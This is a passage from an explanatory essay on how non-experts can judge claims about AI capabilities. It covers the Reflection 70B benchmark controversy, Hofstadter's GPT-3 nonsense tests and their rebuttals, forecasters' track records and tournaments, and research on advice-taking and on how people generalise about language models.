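CNN also reminded its readers that Shumer had apologised in 2024. On 5 September that year, he released Reflection 70B, a language model he called the best open-source model in the world, along with a chart of its scores on standard tests. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) explains that the outlet first reported the scores as Shumer presented them because it lacked the time and resources to run the tests itself. Within days, outside testers were getting much lower scores. Some users suspected that the online version was passing on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised on 10 September and said he had got ahead of himself.

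Almost a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published the model's files, the data and the code for the tests. He had found a bug that inflated some of the scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the corrections. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores rose slightly. Chaudhary denied that the online version had ever used Claude. One sceptic replied that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to fit his story.

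Anyone with enough computing power could now test the published model and judge its scores without relying on either man's reputation. But nobody could go back and examine the online service as it had run in early September, so people still had to decide whether to believe Chaudhary about what had produced its answers.

The apology also affects some claims in the 2026 essay more than others. Readers could not run Shumer's app, and his earlier overstatement was a good reason to discount his account of how well it worked. Those who took his advice and gave a leading model one of their own contracts had no reason to doubt what they saw because of that overstatement, although people also make mistakes when they judge a model by using it.

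### Why success and failure weigh differently

Shumer told readers whose first attempt disappointed them to rephrase the request, add context and try again. A few failures are much weaker evidence that a system can't do a task than they seem, so trying again isn't necessarily a refusal to accept bad news.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen nothing but failures can reject any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest value she cannot reject, at 95% confidence, is:

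p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five failures in five tries, the upper limit on the success rate is about 45%, so a model that does the task nearly half the time could produce that result. Thirty failures in thirty tries lower the limit to about 10%, and it takes about 300 straight failures to lower it to 1%. The tries also have to be independent. Many systems let a tester turn off randomness in word choice, and then thirty repetitions of the same prompt give little more information than one.

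A single success, like a single failure, is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. One success in one try rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%.

The asymmetry between success and failure appears when the question is whether the system can do the task at all, because results depend on the prompt, tools and settings. The probability p applies only to one combination of these, so thirty failures with one prompt limit p for that prompt but show nothing definite about the next one. One success with any prompt proves that the system can do the task, but a tester would have to try every prompt to prove that it can't. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, an account of experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, argues that a user can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, since a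 slightly different prompt may do much better.

A success is evidence of ability only if it didn't come from chance or the tester's help. A model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, and a tester who rewrites a prompt forty times may end up putting the answer into it. Failures can also be informative. If many skilled people have tried hard, in different ways, to get a system to do something and all have failed, it is reasonable to believe that it cannot, even without proof. A hospital that is thinking of buying a system also needs to know how often it will work with the prompts its own staff will write. For that purpose, thirty failures with an ordinary prompt may be enough evidence, even if an expert could get better results from the same model.

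### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. Few people had thought longer about how a machine might come to have a self. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), written for The Economist, he described an experiment in which he and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions. GPT-3 answered them without noting that they were absurd. According to its answers, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017.

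Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose. He thought most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in published text.

Hofstadter had tested the system before writing about it, which Chomsky and his co-authors failed to do the following year. He had also printed the questions, so other people with access to GPT-3 could try them. A forum user called rictic did so and described the result in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). Rictic told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsensical questions and to answer the others, then tossed a coin each time to decide which sort to ask. In a single run with no retries, GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense from sensible questions. Rictic also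 pointed out that a Sudanese refugee had nearly crossed the Channel on foot in 2015, so one of the supposedly absurd questions, about the record for walking across it, was less absurd than intended.

The changed prompt helped because GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and a list of solemn questions most naturally continues with solemn answers. One commenter compared GPT-3 to a student who assumes the teacher wants an answer and makes one up. Each silly answer then became part of the text, which made another silly answer more likely.

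Rictic had borrowed the technique from earlier experiments. In those described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a similar instruction with some examples led GPT-3 to catch 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed asked how to calculate the volume of a square. It also accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and most of those it rejected were unanswerable, such as one asking for a stranger's password. These counts exclude a harder test, in which the tester rewrote the nonsense examples from the prompt as sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including one asking why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Rainbows and Hawaii had both appeared in a nonsense example, and GPT-3 seems to have responded to those words.

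Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly suspected that in rictic's test GPT-3 had been separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible ones from nonsense. Davis (2022) added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", and asked odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis played the clarinet. It correctly said that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but said the same of 7 April. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was certainly not reliable, and he noted that his sample was very small.

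Another commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argued that the new prompt had made the test easier. People rarely ask nonsensical questions, so without a warning GPT-3 might start from about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense. With a warning, it might start from 1 in 3. Reaching 80% confidence from 1 in 3 takes evidence eight times as likely to appear in a nonsensical question as in a sensible one, and an odd pairing of words may be enough. Without the warning, the evidence must be about 40,000 times as likely, and a system could hardly find that unless it understood what bridges and countries are. The starting figures are guesses, but the argument is good. The two prompts measured different abilities, so rictic's success did not show that GPT-3 could notice nonsense without a warning.

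It did show that Hofstadter had inferred too much from his transcripts. They established that GPT-3 would answer absurd questions if nobody suggested it might do otherwise, but not that it was unable to tell such questions from sensible ones, and still less that it had no concepts. Readers could discover the mistake about telling questions apart without knowing any cognitive science. Later in 2022, a commenter reported that the newly released ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt.

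By the following summer Hofstadter had changed his mind in public. In Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long held that symbols have meaning when they keep track of things in the world, consistently and over a long time. He said ChatGPT still talked nonsense at times and had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). But so much of its output was coherent that he felt he had to start granting meaning to its words. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and ideas implied thinking and so some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

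The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), which drew attention to the interview, observes that many people had found Hofstadter a convincing authority when he was dismissive of such systems. It adds that he had voiced similar worries in private since at least 2014. If so, readers who deferred to the Economist essay relied on only part of what he thought, which is the problem Hanson had raised. Hofstadter's new opinion calls for the same care as the old one. Anyone can check whether a chatbot's answers are coherent, but testing what that coherence implies about consciousness was no easier in 2023 than it had been a year earlier.

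## The case for going by track records, and what the records show

A third way of judging capability claims is to give a speaker weight in proportion to her track record, meaning how often her earlier checkable statements turned out to be right. On this view, her prizes count for little, and so do a reader's own impressions of a chatbot. Probably few of the people who believed Hofstadter about GPT-3 in 2022 asked how his earlier statements about AI had turned out.

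Track records are most useful for judging claims about the future, where a reader has nothing to test and eminent researchers disagree. Many of those researchers predicted in 2016 or 2022 what AI would be doing by now, and anyone can check whether they were right.

### How a novice can keep score

Goldman argues that a novice can often check an expert's past answers without being an expert herself, because she can wait until the right answer is plain to everyone, as in his eclipse example. This is his reply to the objection that using track records is circular, since the novice would seem to need the right answers already in order to mark the expert's. If someone keeps correctly predicting things that she could only have guessed at, she can infer that this person has a way of knowing that she lacks, even if she doesn't understand what it is.

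The successes also have to be too many, or too specific, to be luck. Goldman points out that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and that the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon could have chosen from indefinitely many wrong procedures. Most well-known AI forecasts are much easier to get right by luck, because they are only about whether AI will do something by a given year. If 1,000 people answered five such questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right.

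Asking forecasters for probabilities gives more information. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Averaged over many questions, the score rewards people who are confident only when they have reason to be.

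Goldman admits that a novice can seldom get an expert's full track record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research two expert witnesses. With AI, the usual difficulty is that public figures make vague statements and people remember only the most embarrassing or most impressive ones.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) considered the track record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by then was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else. But he argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had spent a long time on it, because several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions had gone badly.

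In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and both have since proved central to AI progress. But Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end.

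Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought selecting someone's failures was normally bad practice, but fair for a person who was so highly respected and who often drew attention to his own successes. The selection may be fair, but a list of someone's mistakes can't show how often he is right. It can reveal a type of mistake, and the 1999 prediction looks a lot like the 2022 one, because in both Yudkowsky was very confident that an emerging technology would soon cause human extinction.

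One critic in the comments replied that most people with cleaner records had never made any big claims. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that scoring people as Garfinkel had done would favour those who say little. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed discounting the confidence while still taking the ideas seriously.

Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. Another commenter showed why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction has only a ten-thousandth of its usual value, because it helps only if we survive AI. If the figure is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore needs an accurate number, while a researcher looking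 for ideas can manage without one. Garfinkel has the stronger argument about forecasts, although his evidence was too selective to establish how much to discount Yudkowsky's.

### The 2022 tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids cherry-picking because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

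The superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting other subjects. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If a good record on other subjects were enough, they should have done well on AI too.

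By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
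| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but not well. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the superforecasters' probability, but still thought it very unlikely.

The experts' lead is also easy to overstate, because the four outcomes had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. On a single surprise, the experts' probability was about three times as high. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would make their probability for the whole set about 65 times as high, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

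Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The Brier score, where lower is better, helps explain how the superforecasters could offset their worse results on AI. For the Olympiad they would have scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 2.3% does only slightly better than one who gave it 8.6%. But about 17 such non-events would offset the gap on the Olympiad question, and many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

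Another part of the explanation is that the experts expected more from both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Whether knowledge of a subject appears to beat skill at forecasting therefore depends on which of these results one looks at.

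Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. A reader choosing between a superforecaster's forecast and an expert's would thus have gained more by taking the median of many people's forecasts, and could have done at least as well by extending the trend.

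The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. The institute warned that the experts who signed up might not be representative of their fields.

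### Forecasts made since then

Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience of AI, but few had more than five years, and the organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Their median forecasts for benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, were good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were a little too optimistic about a programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual).

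They did much worse at predicting what happened outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who thought it would take longer.

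The writer Benjamin Todd belongs to a more select group, a panel of leading experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 and questions regularly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On this question, the newsletter's readers had been closer than most of the panel, and they had made their forecasts months earlier.

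Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. A reader who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Events have otherwise moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

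Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a difficult benchmark has doubled its score, and the equivalent step from 10% is to 20% rather than 12%. A forecaster who adds the same few points every year will underestimate scores by more each time.

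Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

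More recent forecasts have had the same trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was an hour and a half, and both groups' median forecasts were close to three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model.

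The superforecasters had nonetheless learned from their mistakes. Since the previous summer, they had raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had. They now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Anyone who had stopped listening to superforecasters because of the Olympiad would have missed this. A track record describes how someone judged in the past, and people who check their own accuracy are more likely than most to notice when they need to change.

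Forecasts about AI are not always too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey in which AI researchers had predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts to be about "just right". Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of bias towards expecting progress too soon. Todd's 18 months followed an acceleration, and few forecasters look accurate after an acceleration. Shifting every forecast earlier now would assume that the acceleration will continue.

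The verdict also depends on which forecasts people score. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site counts a prediction as a miss if its deadline passes, even if the event happens soon afterwards. Company leaders can therefore look like very poor forecasters in its tally but only slightly overoptimistic in Todd's.

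### The records of four people

Readers usually have to decide whether to trust one person rather than a group, and several of the best-known commentators on AI have made statements clear enough to check.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later there are still plenty of radiologists, and forecasters expect their numbers to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation from an interview that June. He said he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his picture of the profession on a former student who "never talked to people" and only interpreted scans.

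Hinton was closer to right about the software. He said about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans had federal approval. He had also defended neural networks for decades while much of the field thought they were a dead end, a far bigger judgment than the one about radiologists. His mistake was about hospitals, where Ballantyne would call him a trespasser.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that machines could not learn some very simple facts from text alone. His example was that if you push a table, the object on top moves with it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, ChatGPT was correctly saying that the object would move. LeCun can reply that describing what happens to the object is not the same as understanding it, but that reply makes his claim much harder to score than it sounded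 at the time.

He had done much better in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning from unlabelled data was most of the cake, learning from human-labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. Companies later built language models in roughly those proportions, although learning from rewards has since taken on a considerably larger role than he gave it.

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Those were bad misses. But Marcus also correctly warned, early and often, that language models would keep making things up. Early in 2024 he predicted several models at about GPT-4's level, a price war, no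 solution to invented answers and no massive advance that year. The first three predictions came true, and o1, which OpenAI released that September, makes the fourth debatable. He has been better at judging the faults of existing systems than at predicting what their successors could do. His claim about a wall is also hard to score, because it isn't tied to a particular measure or date.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams writes that it has held up surprisingly well. It was too slow in places. Kokotajlo had AI matching human experts at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system was already playing at a strong human level in late 2022. *AI 2027* has so far been somewhat too fast. People now read the 2021 scenario partly because it turned out well, and they have forgotten others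 that didn't. Still, a long, detailed scenario is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question, so its success deserves more credit.

Williams thinks that people who expect rapid progress have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. The tournament and Todd's review both support him. Forecasts of rapid change in jobs and the economy have a weaker record. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

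### Why some forecasts are more reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of a dispute about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its errors, and Klein had studied its successes among people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for present signs to indicate what will happen next, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can meet both conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts meet neither, even when they feel confident.

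These conditions explain much of the pattern. Benchmark scores have risen fairly steadily, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right, so it makes sense that the median forecasts for 2025 were good. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less data to extrapolate from. Hinton had decades of feedback about neural networks but none about how hospitals hire. Researchers who predict a date in the 2050s won't get feedback on that prediction until after they retire.

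The superforecasters had met both conditions, but in world politics. There, a forecast that nothing dramatic will happen in the next few months is usually right, and forecasters learn from feedback to make it. In AI the usual pattern has been rapid growth, so the same habit led them to make poor forecasts. Forecasters with a good general record can still have a weakness like this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions in which the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

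Kahneman and Klein also accepted that where the available signs predict outcomes only weakly, a simple formula often beats human judgement because it uses those signs consistently. That fits the success of trend extrapolation in the tournament. Their account doesn't explain the record of Kokotajlo, who had little chance to practise on five-year AI scenarios and reasoned through each year in turn instead of relying on intuition. It also doesn't help a forecaster recognise when a regular environment is about to change, which was Todd's problem in early 2025.

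### Objections to relying on records

Forecasting may be a different skill from judging what AI systems can do now. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) support him. A team of AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but a year later the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville says his claim was probably true when he made it, but he has given up the suspicion behind it, that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

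So someone can describe today's systems accurately and still misjudge where they are going, as Marcus has also done. Conversely, a superforecaster can extend a trend line without ever having used the model in question. The objection is sound, but it only shows that the record has to match the claim. For a claim about what a current model can do, the relevant record is how well the speaker's earlier descriptions of then-current models held up when other people tried those models. Such descriptions are quick to check, as readers of the Chomsky essay found, but people seldom collect them as systematically as forecasts.

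A more serious problem is that accuracy on short-run questions may not help us judge claims about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and any view of long-run risk.

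This may be partly because 38 questions are too few and the participants' scores were too similar. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has by then affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. For now, knowing who was right about 2025 doesn't help a reader decide whom to believe about 2100. The old predictions that Garfinkel collected test long-range judgement more directly, but there are far too few to give a reliable score.

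Records can also mislead when everyone relies on them. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how accurate the others' predictions had been. In one version, the scientists ranked each other but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also moved towards the beliefs of those with the best records. Listening to the top scorers made the community less accurate overall and worse at recognising its real experts, because people converged too early on the opinions of a few.

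Real scientists have more to go on than coin tosses, and a layperson who follows a good forecaster doesn't make the forecaster less accurate. The danger is that forecasters will follow one another, so that a dozen people with good records provide only one independent opinion. That doesn't seem to have happened in the 2022 tournament. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others, and their stubbornness may have helped make the median forecast so much more accurate than the typical individual one.

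## How people judge AI systems from use, and how far they heed advice

The forecasters who would not change their minds in the 2022 tournament behaved much as people do in laboratory experiments on advice. For decades, psychologists have measured how far people move towards someone else's opinion. More recently, researchers have measured how well people judge AI systems they have used themselves.

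### How far people move towards advice

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used a simple design that has become standard. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the year of a historical event. She then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight she gives the advice is the fraction of the distance she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

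Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1840, her adviser says 1870, and she settles on 1849. She has moved 9 of the 30 years toward her adviser's answer, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave advice roughly that much weight. *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Phoebe Bailey and colleagues, 2022) put the average at about 0.39.

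Whether a weight of 0.3 on advice is too low depends on the adviser's accuracy. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, the best weight is 0.5, which cuts the average squared error by 50%. A weight of 0.3 still cuts it by 42%, so a person who undervalues an equal loses little. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of the person's own, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49%. Underweighting advice therefore increases error most when the adviser is an expert, which supports Huemer's complaint that people overrate their own impressions.

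Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Someone who has tried a chatbot and then reads an expert's verdict on it is usually in this position. She remembers the chatbot's replies, but the expert has given her only a conclusion.

Participants gave more weight to advice from good advisers than from poor ones, though still not enough, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people who knew more about a subject gave advice less weight, and that everyone gave less weight to advice far from their own first estimate. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore asked people to guess how much strangers weighed from photographs. Participants relied on advice too little when the task was easy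 and too much when it was hard.

If that last result carries over to AI, people will tend to discount experts about what a chatbot can do, since typing in a question and reading the reply feels easy, and trust them too much about when machines will surpass humans, since almost nobody feels able to work that out. The track records in the previous section suggest that this is the opposite of how people should treat many forecasts. Applying the result to AI is conjecture, however, because most of these experiments used questions with numerical answers, and the adviser was often just another participant.

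### Whose word people take about AI

There is much less evidence about whom people believe about AI itself. The best-known survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed in the second half of 2024. The researchers found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

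Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs (64% against 39%), but 62% of the experts foresaw fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The two groups were about equally worried that people would get inaccurate information from AI.

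The public survey finished ten weeks before the expert survey did, so respondents could not have known its results, and these gaps don't show that Americans had heard the experts and rejected their advice. Many also had little experience of their own to go on. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* found that a third of adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with nearly all the experts. It also found that, among users, the public was far less likely than the experts to call chatbots very helpful. The experts may have known how to get more out of them, or people who like AI may be more likely to make a career of it.

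Other surveys have asked about trust more directly. In 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 60% of Americans thought scientists' findings benefited people like them, compared with 44% for climate scientists and 35% for AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three groups on credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to the public. Respondents rated AI scientists worst overall, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences.

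A reckless researcher may still know exactly what her system can do. Someone who ignores her capability claims because she seems reckless has confused trust in her caution with trust in her knowledge. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists. Levy argued that people use credentials only to extend trust they already have. On AI, that trust did not yet divide people along political lines as it did on climate.

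### Generalising from a few answers

Someone who would rather rely on direct assessment can try only a few of the things she might want a system to do, so she has to guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. She then sees how the model answers a different question, x′, and her belief becomes b(x | x′, f). This updated belief is what they call the human generalization function. The change is:

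Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If someone gives a model a 50% chance of answering a question about metabolism, then lowers that to 30% after watching it fail a chemistry question, the change is −0.2.

The researchers paid people online to make 18,972 of these judgements about an unnamed model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's minds about the other. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and asked mainly about those.

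People generalised in fairly regular ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the model being judged had answered the first question correctly were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The way people generalise can make a better model less useful to them. A benchmark measures a model on a fixed set of questions, but users decide for themselves what to ask. The success rate they experience is:

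Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. That share depends on the model, because people give a model the work they think it can do.

Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If she concludes that the second, more capable model is good at mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, it will be wrong a third of the time.

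The researchers tested whether this happens with eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched human expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, but worst, at 0.379, for a cautious user who needs to be 99% sure.

GPT-4's last place in the second result could be chance, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold and the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much a person doubts the model on questions it goes on to get wrong. Scores this low mean that the simulated person gave every model, good or bad, about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The evidence for general overconfidence is therefore better than the evidence that stronger models cause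 more of it.

People's individual misjudgements are understandable. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out a household's marginal propensity to consume but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of three footballers as they swapped positions but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Participants who saw the correct answers raised their estimates of how likely it was to get the questions it failed right, which would probably have been reasonable for a human student.

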